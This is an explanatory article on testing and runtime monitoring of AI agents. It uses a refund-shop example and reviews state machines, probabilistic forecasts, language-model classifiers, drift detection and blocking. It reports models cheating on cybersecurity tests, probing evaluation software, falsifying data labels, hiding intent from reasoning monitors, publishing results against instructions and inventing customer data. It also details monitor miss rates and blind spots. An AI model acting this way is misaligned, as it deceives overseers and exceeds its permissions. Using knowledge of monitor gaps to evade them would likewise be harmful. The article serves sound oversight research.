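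To estimate how many violations a model judge misses, people have to read runs that it didn't flag. If one in 200 of those runs contains a violation, a person who reads 100 has a 61% chance of finding none. Unchecked model judges are one reason Dantas and colleagues rated 12 of the 38 studies they reviewed as having a high risk of bias.

Known incidents offer a partial check on how many failures a judge catches. After Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Claude found all four known incidents and no others as severe. Four incidents are too few to establish a high detection rate, since a judge that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests by the same outside partner, so they don't show how well Claude would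 recognise a different kind of incident.

OpenAI's figures of 34 and 73 flags have a related weakness. The monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and the same system card says that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect misconduct that the monitor could no longer detect. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be visible without the reasoning, so this concern applies mostly to subtler misconduct. The monitor also raises false alarms, and its highest severity level has come up only in false alarms or in artificial tests of the monitor.

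Fixed checks can also give wrong verdicts if the agent finds a way around the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Some models probed the evaluation software for the answers, according to The Decoder. A check that tests only whether the answer is right would count a successful cheat as a pass. Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve this, because the models often failed to admit what they had done.

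### Models that recognise a test

A sample of test runs can represent real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92.

More recent models often mention that they might be in a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI's system card summarises the results. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

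In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The large number of runs was worthwhile because, at Astra's rate, 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of showing no falsification. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the earlier formula, that puts the rate below 0.015%, but only for runs like those in the test. Apollo concluded that, given the awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

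A tester can roughly allow for test awareness by excluding runs in which the agent mentions a test. If that removes 41% of 300 clean runs, the remaining 177 give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.7% instead of 1%. OpenAI did something similar with its replayed coding tasks, where Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Without the cases in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But an agent can recognise a test without writing that down, and the remaining runs may be the ones that gave it the least incentive to misbehave.

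Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in use. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in them. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they were not real, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about real networks. But models can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. According to the system card, models from other developers have described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online.

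## Monitoring an agent while it runs

The shop cannot be sure from tests how its refund agent will behave in service, because the agent may recognise a test and because customers, tools and the agent's memory keep changing. The shop therefore needs a monitor, a component that reads a run while it happens and gives a verdict or a score. A monitor has less time than a tester and often less information.

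### What a monitor can see

| Source | What it shows in a refund run | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The agent called the identity tool, then the refund tool | Whether the identity check passed |
| Arguments | The refund is for $64 on this order | Whether $64 is the right amount |
| Results | The refund tool reported success | Whether the money moved |
| Messages | The agent promised the customer a refund | Whether the agent issued one |
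| Written reasoning | The agent plans to skip the identity check | Plans that the agent doesn't write down |
| Outside effects | The bank's records show two payments | Why the agent paid twice |

The choice of source matters for the double refund from the earlier tests, in which the confirmation of the first payment was lost and the agent paid again. If a monitor counts refund calls, it correctly reports a breach of R3, but it would also report one if the first request had never reached the tool and the customer had been paid only once. A monitor that counts confirmed refunds would correctly report no breach in that harmless case, but it misses the real double payment. Only the payment records distinguish the two cases, and they may arrive hours later.

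The information needed to monitor an agent may also be held in several places. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. Different organisations hold the data on what those agents did and don't share it with each other.

### Two rules as state machines

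For an exact rule, the monitor can be a state machine, which has a few states and moves between them when certain events occur. The machine for R1, which requires an identity check before any refund, starts as *undecided*. It moves to *satisfied* if a check passes, or to *violated* if the agent issues a refund first. No other event changes its state, and once it is satisfied or violated, it stays that way.

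R4 requires a handover within three steps of the second failed check, so its machine has to count. It starts a three-step countdown at the second failure. A handover during the countdown satisfies the rule, and a third step without one violates it. In the constructed run below, both machines read the same events.

| Step | Event | R1 monitor | R4 monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent looks up the order | Undecided | Undecided, no failed check |
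| 1 | Identity check fails | Undecided | Undecided, one failed check |
| 2 | Identity check fails | Undecided | Undecided, 3 steps left |
| 3 | Agent asks for the postcode | Undecided | Undecided, 2 steps left |
| 4 | Identity check passes | **Satisfied** | Undecided, 1 step left |
| 5 | Agent refunds $64 | Satisfied | **Violated** |

A rule is "satisfied" if no continuation of the run can break it, "violated" if no continuation can satisfy it, and "undecided" if both outcomes are still possible. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart worked out this three-valued reading of temporal logic in the 2000s.

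R1 is satisfied from step 4 because any later refund will come after a passed check. This holds only if each run concerns a single customer. If a run involved two customers, the shop would need a separate machine for each customer.

The agent breaks R4 at step 5 even though the customer turned out to be genuine. R4 has no exception for a third check that passes, so a shop that wants one has to add it. After step 4, the machine shows that only a handover can satisfy R4. If the machine receives the proposed refund before the tool runs, it can raise the alarm before the money is sent.

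Some rules can't be satisfied until the run ends. The agent could always issue another refund based on old data, so R5 stays undecided until the agent breaks it or the run ends. If the run ends without a breach, R5 is satisfied, whereas an R4 countdown that is still running becomes a violation. A dashboard that shows a green light for every rule not yet violated would hide this difference. It would also hide a missing timestamp, which makes R5 impossible to check, so the monitor should report missing data separately.

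These machines need little memory because they store only their current state, however long the run gets. They raise no false alarms if the log is accurate and the shop has defined the events correctly.

### Estimating the chance of a violation

A countdown shows how many steps the agent has left but not how likely it is to use them properly. Some monitors estimate that likelihood from earlier runs. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes one that first records the agent's calls and translates them into moves between a few states that a developer has defined. For the refund agent, hundreds of different conversations might all map to the same state, "identity unverified, one failed check".

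The software uses these moves to learn a *Markov decision process*, a model that separates the agent's choices from chance outcomes. In each state the agent picks an action, such as an identity check, and the model gives the probability of each result, such as 90% for a pass. The software learns these probabilities online, updating them from observed frequencies while the agent works.

A *probabilistic model checker* then computes the chance of reaching a particular state. AgentGuard uses an existing checker called Storm. If that chance crosses a limit, the software can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

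The calculation is easiest to follow if the model also includes how often the agent picks each action, which turns the decision process into a *Markov chain*. The chance of ever reaching the bad state from state $s$ is

$$P_{\text{bad}}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, P_{\text{bad}}(s')$$

where $P_{\text{bad}}$ is 1 in the bad state and 0 in any state from which the agent can no longer reach it. For R1, suppose that 90% of complaints go straight to a passed check, 8% to a failed check, and 2% to a refund without any check. After a failed check, 70% lead to a pass, 20% to a handover and 10% to an unchecked refund. The risk is then 10% after a failed check and $0.02 + 0.08 \times 0.10 = 2.8\%$ at the start. With an alarm limit of 5%, the first failed check would trigger the alarm.

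A decision process doesn't fix the agent's choices, so the model checker computes a maximum or minimum over all of them. For R1 the maximum risk is useless because it is 100% in every state without a passed check, since the agent could always issue the refund at once. Koohestani suggests using the maximum chance of *success* as a forecast. That figure assumes the agent always makes the best choice, so it will be too optimistic for an agent that doesn't.

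AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Koohestani connected it to RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs, to estimate values such as the chance of a successful fix and the number of cycles left. He reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so the paper doesn't show how good AgentGuard's warnings are. Developers have to define the states by hand, and rechecking takes longer as the model grows.

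### The household-agent study

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) measured whether such forecasts prevent harm. It reports a 65.37% reduction in unsafe actions by a household agent, a figure that Dantas and colleagues cite in support of runtime monitoring.

The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and carried out simulated household tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. For each task, the researchers recorded 30 runs and built a Markov chain from them. At every step, the monitor estimated the chance that the run would stay safe. If this fell below a threshold, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt that named the rule, the current state and the predicted risk.

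| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

The 65.37% figure is the relative drop from 40.63% to 14.07%. Without a monitor, the shares of unsafe and completed tasks add up to 100%. If no task counts as both, about 38% of tasks with warnings ended safely but unfinished.

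The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from accurate forecasts. It has no comparison in which the agent gets the same warnings at random moments, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the household tasks. For simulated self-driving cars, Wang and Wei measured false-alarm rates on safe drives of 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The household tasks used a threshold of 0.9, so many of their warnings may have been unnecessary.

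Thirty runs also give little information about rare events. To avoid treating an event as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet, the researchers add one imaginary observation of every possible transition:

$$\hat P(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ is the number of all moves out of state $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of possible next states. If a state has three possible next states and none of ten visits led to the bad one, the estimated risk is still 1 in 13, or about 8%. The researchers calculate that it would take between 530 and 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that such forecasts are within ten percentage points of the truth.

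Each household chain also came from earlier runs of the same task that the monitor would oversee, and the shop won't have such runs for new complaints. In a Markov chain, the future depends only on the current state. If the refund agent has written a note that identity checks annoy people, it may be more likely to skip them, and a chain whose states don't include the agent's notes will underestimate that risk.

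### Language models as monitors

When nobody can define the relevant events in advance, a language model can judge the agent's actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a judge for the coding agent Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command. In auto mode, a language-model classifier approves or blocks the action. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without the classifier's approval.

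The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the tools' results. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier, and leaving out the results keeps hostile text from websites and files away from it. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. But if the agent deletes a job that the user never named, a classifier without the tools' results can't tell whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up.

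Each action first goes through a quick check that leans towards blocking. If the check flags the action, the classifier reasons about it at length before deciding whether to block it. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the two steps together wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. They missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Because there were so few cases, the Wilson interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. A refund monitor could take "please just sort this out" as approval of a $250 refund.

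More recent figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one approval request per session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic, which ran the comparison, sells the product. But the gap is large, and people approve 97% of approval requests in real use.

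In the same post, Anthropic reports that Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. After improvements, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from a harder test, in which researchers placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and judged 253 of the agent's actions. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the forbidden actions and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. The miss rate was 70.3% among the kinds of action that go to the classifier. These cases were difficult by design, so 81% does not predict the miss rate in everyday use, and 17% is not an upper limit for difficult cases. A shop would have to measure the error rate on its own borderline cases, such as a customer who has approval for one refund and asks for another.

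A monitor can also read the agent's written reasoning, where a bad plan may appear before the agent acts on it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a language model reading this reasoning could detect misconduct, including subverting tests in coding tasks. But when OpenAI penalised models for bad thoughts during training, most of the misconduct continued and the models hid their intent. Recent error rates comparable to those for Anthropic's classifier are hard to find, and they would go out of date quickly because they depend on how openly each new model writes down its plans.

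### Judging the whole sequence

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitor for agents that work alone for hours or days. OpenAI had given its staff limited access to a model built for such work. In one run, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, an internal chat service, but it also published them on GitHub, a public site for code. Existing tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour, and OpenAI paused access while it rebuilt the safeguards.

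The new monitor reads the whole run so far and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The whole run matters because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. Agents can also learn what a monitor misses and adjust their behavior to avoid detection. If the monitor detects a possible problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

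OpenAI tested the system by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI doesn't report the number of replays or an error rate. A replayed model doesn't always repeat its misconduct, so a clean replay may be due to luck.

The severity rating is also open to question. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. A monitor has to judge a command before anyone knows the outcome, and by that standard this was a serious miss.

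A monitor that reads one run at a time can also miss coordination between agents. Agents coordinated in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one of an agent's actions in 10,000 is bad, and that the monitor catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. Of the 10,094 alarms, fewer than 1 in 100 are real. In general, with $p$ for the share of bad actions, $r$ for the share of them that the monitor catches and $f$ for its false-alarm rate,

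$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

Catching more bad actions would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught all 100, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. To make half of them real, the shop would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500. With the error rates of Anthropic's classifier (0.4% false alarms and 17% missed bad actions) and the same share of bad actions, about 2% of alarms would be real.

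The shop can also run the monitor only on the types of action that are more likely to be bad. If all the bad actions are refunds, and one action in ten is a refund, then one refund in 1,000 is bad. If the original monitor checked only refunds, about 9% of its alarms would be real.

Anthropic's quick check alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a second, more careful check of the flagged actions clears about 95% of those false alarms, but it raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

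False alarms accumulate over a run. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, it interrupts about 39% of harmless 50-step runs at least once. At 0.4% per step, it interrupts about 18%. How much these interruptions matter depends on what happens after an alarm. In Claude Code, the agent usually tries another way, and a person gets involved after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

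### Slow changes across sessions

An agent can change gradually without breaking a rule in any single run, like the refund agent whose notes led it to skip an identity check after 40 acceptable runs. To detect such drift, the shop has to compare many runs with a fixed baseline.

In a constructed example, the agent used to pay half of the complaints about one courier without asking for a photo. The shop receives about 100 such complaints a week, so chance alone typically moves the weekly share by about five percentage points. A limit of three times that, 15 points above normal, would avoid most false alarms but miss a slow rise. A *cumulative sum*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up small deviations instead:

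$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 50 - 2.5)$$

Here $x_t$ is this week's percentage, 50 is the baseline, and the 2.5 keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. The shop raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes 25.

| Week | Paid without a photo | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 55% | 3 |
| 4 | 56% | 6.5 |
| 5 | 58% | 12 |
| 6 | 59% | 18.5 |
| 7 | 60% | 26, alarm |

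No week comes close to the 65% that would trigger the simple limit. The alarm doesn't show the cause, which could be that the agent has become careless or that the courier has started breaking more kettles. To find out, the shop can give the agent the same set of test complaints every week, with a copy of its current memory. If its decisions on them change by more than chance would explain, the cause is in the agent or its tools.

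The baseline has to stay fixed, because one recalculated from the last few weeks will shift with a slow change and hide it. Monitors that learn from past runs have related problems. Wang and Wei build their Markov chain before deployment and don't update it, so it can't reflect new behavior. AgentGuard updates its model, but if old and new observations count equally, the old ones can hide a change. Suppose the agent skipped the check in 20 of 2,000 earlier cases and in 10 of the latest 100. The pooled estimate is 1.4%, although the current rate is about 10%.

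Changes to the model, prompts or tools are easier to detect than gradual ones because the shop can compare the current versions with those it tested. Deciding which differences invalidate a claim takes a separate analysis. There is little research on gradual changes, even though EU law already requires makers of medical devices to keep monitoring them after sale, as Mirto and colleagues point out.

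### Delay, computing and people

The agent has to wait if a monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. For the household agent, computing a forecast took 430 milliseconds on average. With the answers for all states computed in advance, looking one up took less than 50 milliseconds. A model that reasons about an action usually takes longer.

A monitor that runs alongside the agent doesn't make it wait, but the alarm may come too late. In March 2026 an agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. If the refund agent issues 200 refunds evenly over 24 hours, it issues about 17 in two hours. Forecasts don't always leave enough time to act either. In the driving simulations, at the threshold that produced no false alarms, warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation.

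Monitoring whole runs also takes more computing than checking single actions. If a model rereads everything so far at each of 50 steps, it processes $1 + 2 + \dots + 50 = 1{,}275$ steps' worth of text. If it reads only at every tenth step, it processes 150, but a bad action may go unnoticed for nine steps. Storing intermediate results reduces the computing needed for rereading. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company has shifted "a lot of compute" to new monitoring systems, according to the blog thezvi.

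The extra computing that monitoring requires can fall quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut it from 23% to about 1% for its constitutional classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations. It did this by checking all traffic lightly and analysing only the suspicious part in depth. Most of the reduction depends on suspicious traffic being rare, so a monitor with many false alarms would lose much of it.

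Human review is harder to scale. At 10,000 actions a day, the monitor with the 1% false-alarm rate raises about 101 alarms. Reviewing each for five minutes would take more than eight hours and find, on average, one real problem. The reviewer also needs to know the subject, for example to judge whether a bank's agent rejected a client for a good reason or discriminated against them. In computer security, where analysts have worked with such alarms for decades, 71% of professionals in monitoring centres have burnout, according to a figure cited by Srikumar and Nguyen.

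### Mature or not yet possible

Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents. Existing tools work with common agent frameworks, and some have reduced unsafe behaviour in experiments. But they are comparing it with younger methods, and only eight of the 38 studies in their review cover methods that work at runtime. They also note that the guarantees cover single steps or short horizons.

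Srikumar and Nguyen argue that there is no mature way yet to monitor agents at scale. They mainly cite the cost of logging, scattered data and reviewers' workload. In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier now checks risky actions by default on most of the company's subscription plans, which is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. But Anthropic controls both the agent and the monitor in auto mode, and the user is there to handle alarms. A bank that combines agents and data from several suppliers has neither advantage.

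The two positions are compatible because they concern different tasks. Checking exact rules against the tool calls of one company's agent is established engineering, but methods for judging long runs that involve several organisations are not yet reliable enough to be called that. The published error rates are too few and too dependent on the test to show otherwise.

Srikumar and Nguyen defend monitoring against critics who would rather restrict what agents can do. They argue that restrictions only work against failures that somebody has predicted, and that monitoring is for the rest. This is a good argument for model-based judges and for detecting drift, but not for state machines like those for R1 and R4, which also catch only the failures somebody thought to specify.

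For now, they advise companies to monitor according to risk, with more effort where mistakes would do more harm. In the shop, exact rules could check every complaint, while a model judges only the refunds. A small random sample of the remaining runs would help detect drift, but it would rarely catch an individual violation. Sampling one run in 1,000 leaves a 99.9% chance of missing any particular violation.

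## Blocking unsafe actions and recovering from them

When a monitor detects an unsafe refund, other software has to stop the payment before it goes through, and the customer's complaint still needs an answer afterwards. Methods for blocking forbidden actions are well developed, but getting the agent from a blocked action to a finished task is much harder.

### Between the proposal and the action

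To move money, a language model writes a tool call, which ordinary software then executes. Paduraru and colleagues place a mediator between these two steps. It checks each proposed action and then allows, rewrites or blocks it, and it can pass risky actions to a verifying agent or a person. This works only if every route to the tool goes through the mediator. If the refund agent can also run code on a machine that stores the payment password, it can issue a refund without going through the mediator.

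Two more responses, stopping safely and rolling back, are useful once a run has gone wrong. The constructed table below shows all six.

| Response | Refund agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Identity checked, $64, fresh data: the refund goes through | The check may have missed something |
| Rewrite | The agent proposes a new card, and the software substitutes the card used for the purchase | Unless the agent learns of the change, it will misinform the customer |
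| Block | The agent proposes a refund before the identity check and gets an error with the reason | The agent may not find a permitted way to continue |
| Ask a person | A $250 refund waits for an employee | The wait may be long |
| Stop safely | The identity tool is down, so the agent informs the customer and hands over the case | Work may remain half finished |
| Roll back | The shop cancels the second of two payments | This works only while the payment is pending |

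A database can undo its own changes, but not their effects elsewhere. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a partial remedy: pair each step of a long transaction with a second action that compensates for it. If an agent cancels an order by mistake, the shop can reinstate it, unless the item has sold out in the meantime. If the agent sends a wrong message, it can only follow up with a correction, and if it sends a customer's address to a stranger, no action can compensate for that. It is therefore safer for an agent to leave the steps it can't undo until last, after the lookups and checks.

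An acceptable action can become unacceptable while it waits for approval. Suppose the order data are five minutes old when the agent proposes a $250 refund, and an employee approves it two hours later. The data are now 125 minutes old, so the refund would break R5. The mediator therefore has to repeat its checks immediately before execution.

### What stopping a run can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a mechanism that only watches a program and stops it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. Its decisions can depend only on the run so far, so stopping the program is justified only when the next step would cause a violation that no later step could undo. Such a mechanism can enforce R1 by stopping the agent just before an unverified refund, but it can't enforce the duty to answer every complaint, because an open complaint could still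 be answered later.

In Schneider's theory, ending a run early is harmless. This doesn't hold for R4, because with the strong "next" operator an agent that stops after the second failed check has broken the rule. Halting the agent during the countdown would cause the violation that the mechanism was supposed to prevent. A mechanism that monitors a single conversation also can't enforce rules that compare runs, such as equal treatment of complaints in Welsh and English.

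In *Edit Automata* (2005), Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied mechanisms that can also suppress actions and insert new ones. Such a mechanism can enforce R4 by inserting the handover itself. The shop's rules let the agent announce a refund before issuing it, and the mechanism can close this gap by holding the message until the refund tool confirms the payment. Ligatti and his colleagues require that a mechanism's output always obey the rule, and that the mechanism preserve the effect of any run that already obeyed it. Software that blocks every refund meets the first requirement for R1 but fails the second.

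Editing can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties. In later work, the three describe many of these as *renewal* properties, which an infinite run satisfies if and only if infinitely many of its prefixes do. One example is "Every refund comes with a written confirmation." The software can hold each refund until the agent has written the confirmation and then release both, which completes another prefix that satisfies the rule.

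The software can hold an action only if the agent doesn't need the reply to continue. The refund agent can't do anything sensible while the software holds its order lookup. Ligatti and Srikar Reddy therefore proposed a model in 2010 in which the mechanism must return some result for every action before it sees the next one. A language model responds to this result as text, so "Blocked: verify the customer's identity first" is more useful than "Error".

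### Shields and verified fallbacks

A blocker that examines only the next step can let an agent walk into a situation with no safe way out. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), compute in advance which situations to avoid. Their *shield* restricts a policy that a machine has learned by trial and error. It needs a safety rule in temporal logic and a model of the surroundings that lists everything that could happen after each action. The computation starts with the set $W_0$ of all states in which no rule is broken, and repeatedly removes the states that have no safe action:

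$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action in } s \text{ leads only to states in } W_k \,\}$$

Once nothing more can be removed, the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in the remaining set. It can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the policy chooses it.

Suppose the shop's handover tool sometimes fails but never twice in a row. With one step of R4's countdown left, a failed handover would break the rule, so the computation removes that state unless an attempt has just failed. With two steps left, the agent can attempt the handover and repeat it if necessary. The shield therefore leaves the agent free for one step after the second failed check and then forces a handover. A simple blocker would let the agent ask for a postcode with two steps left, leaving time for only one handover attempt, which might fail.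 If the handover tool does fail twice in a row, the model of the surroundings is wrong and the shield's guarantee no longer applies.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha describes in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), pairs a sophisticated controller with a simple, verified one. The sophisticated controller normally runs the system, and the simple one takes over if the system approaches the edge of the region from which the simple one can still recover it. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses the control laws of the older 747.

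Language-model agents often have no such fallback. Keeping an aircraft stable is a narrow task with known equations of motion, from which engineers can calculate when to switch. No such equations exist for a conversation with a customer, and a shop uses an agent because a small verified program can't settle every complaint. Stopping the agent isn't always safe either, because it may have cancelled an order without having placed the replacement. The usual fallback is a person, who may not be available. The shop can at least verify a short script that freezes payments, saves the case and gives the customer a reference number.

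The software also needs a rule for when to stop the agent. Paduraru and colleagues add up the unresolved subtasks, pending approvals and active retries at each step. If the total doesn't fall at any step in a fixed window and the run hasn't ended, they treat the run as stuck. An agent that keeps proposing the same blocked refund would meet this condition within a few steps.

### What blocking does to completed tasks

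The safe success rate (SSR), the share of all tasks completed correctly without breaking a rule, shows whether enforcement helps customers as well as preventing violations. In a constructed example, the refund agent handles 100 complaints. It settles 45 within the rules, settles 25 while breaking a rule, and fails to settle 30, so its SSR is 45%. The shop then adds a blocker, which stops the violation in 24 of the 25 rule-breaking runs. In six of those 24, the agent finds a permitted way to settle the complaint, and in the other 18 it gives up. The blocker also mistakenly interrupts ten of the 45 safe runs, and the agent still settles four of them within the rules. The total is now 35 + 4 + 6 = 45 safe successes, the same as before. The shop may still want the blocker because it prevents 24 violations, even though it leaves 24 more customers (18 + 6) without a solution.

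Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Verifier Tax*, using 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the baseline, the model's tool calls went straight to the tools. In the second design, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that could reject a proposed action and give a reason. The third design added the company's policy to the verifier's instructions. The agent had up to three attempts per turn, after which the software let the last proposal through even if the verifier had rejected it. They ran every task three times with each model and design, for a total of 2,970 runs.

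The result that others cite is that the verifier intercepted 94% of forbidden actions, while the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. The figures with and without the policy verifier give a different impression:

| Model and tasks | Completed, baseline | Completed safely, baseline | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
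| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Almost no run was both successful and safe even without blocking, and the verifier did not lower the rate of such runs in any row. The study therefore doesn't show that blocking caused the low figures. Dantas and colleagues overstate the result when they summarise it as "Enforcement reduces SSR", but they rate the certainty of this finding as Very Low because it rests on a single unreplicated study.

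The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B's runs on the retail tasks. In 93.7% of those runs, the agent made up data or used identifiers that it hadn't retrieved. In one case a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this. That run had no verifier, so the agent wasn't evading a block. A verifier might not have blocked the lookup, since its published instructions tell it to approve every tool that searches for a customer.

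Sah and colleagues report that agents failed to find a safe alternative after nearly 85% of interventions, but these agents usually failed even when nothing went wrong with a tool or was rejected. In the two designs with a verifier, they completed 21.3% of the runs that had no rejection or tool error, 18.7% of those with rejections only, 13.1% of those with tool errors only, and 7.7% of those with both. The paper also reports that agents never recovered from a safety rejection in retail, but this is based on three cases, too few to support a rate.

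The increase in computing is better established. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the baseline. Allowing more attempts per turn wouldn't have helped much, because only 28 runs reached three consecutive rejections, and in those the verifier gave the same reason each time.

Sah and colleagues propose a *strict grounding gate*, ordinary code that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result. The shop would also have to accept identifiers from the customer's own messages, or the agent could never look up the first order. The gate would block "John Doe", but it wouldn't detect a customer giving someone else's name.

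Wang and Wei's household-agent study provides better evidence of the harm from crude stopping, since stopping the agent at the strictest threshold reduced the number of completed tasks far more than warnings did. Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that agents recover badly because training rarely includes refusals by a model's own tools, and errors in unfamiliar situations can lead to even less familiar situations. The number of errors over $T$ steps could then grow in proportion to $T^2$ instead of $T$.

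### Checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which intervenes before the model has finished proposing an action. Developers write rules with words such as "before" and "after". One rule allows the agent to open an order only after it has successfully identified the customer who owns that order. The rules can also refer to the shop's current records, which the software reads at the time of the call.

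Agent-C combines the rules, the run so far and the proposed call into one logical formula. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all be true, then checks whether any continuation of the run can still comply with the rules. If none can, Agent-C discards the call. With open models, it can go back to the start of the tool call and make the model continue differently from there. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C asks for a whole new call. After a fixed number of failures, it gives the model an error message instead.

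Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run complies so far and Agent-C returns a tool call, the run still complies after that call is added. The proof covers only compliance with the rules as written. If the agent tries to finish while a required call is missing, the software ends the run with an error instead of making the call. Agent-C also gives less protection against failing tools than a shield does, because its solver only needs to find one compliant continuation. For example, the solver accepts a successful handover in the last step of a countdown as a possible continuation, even if the handover tool is unreliable.

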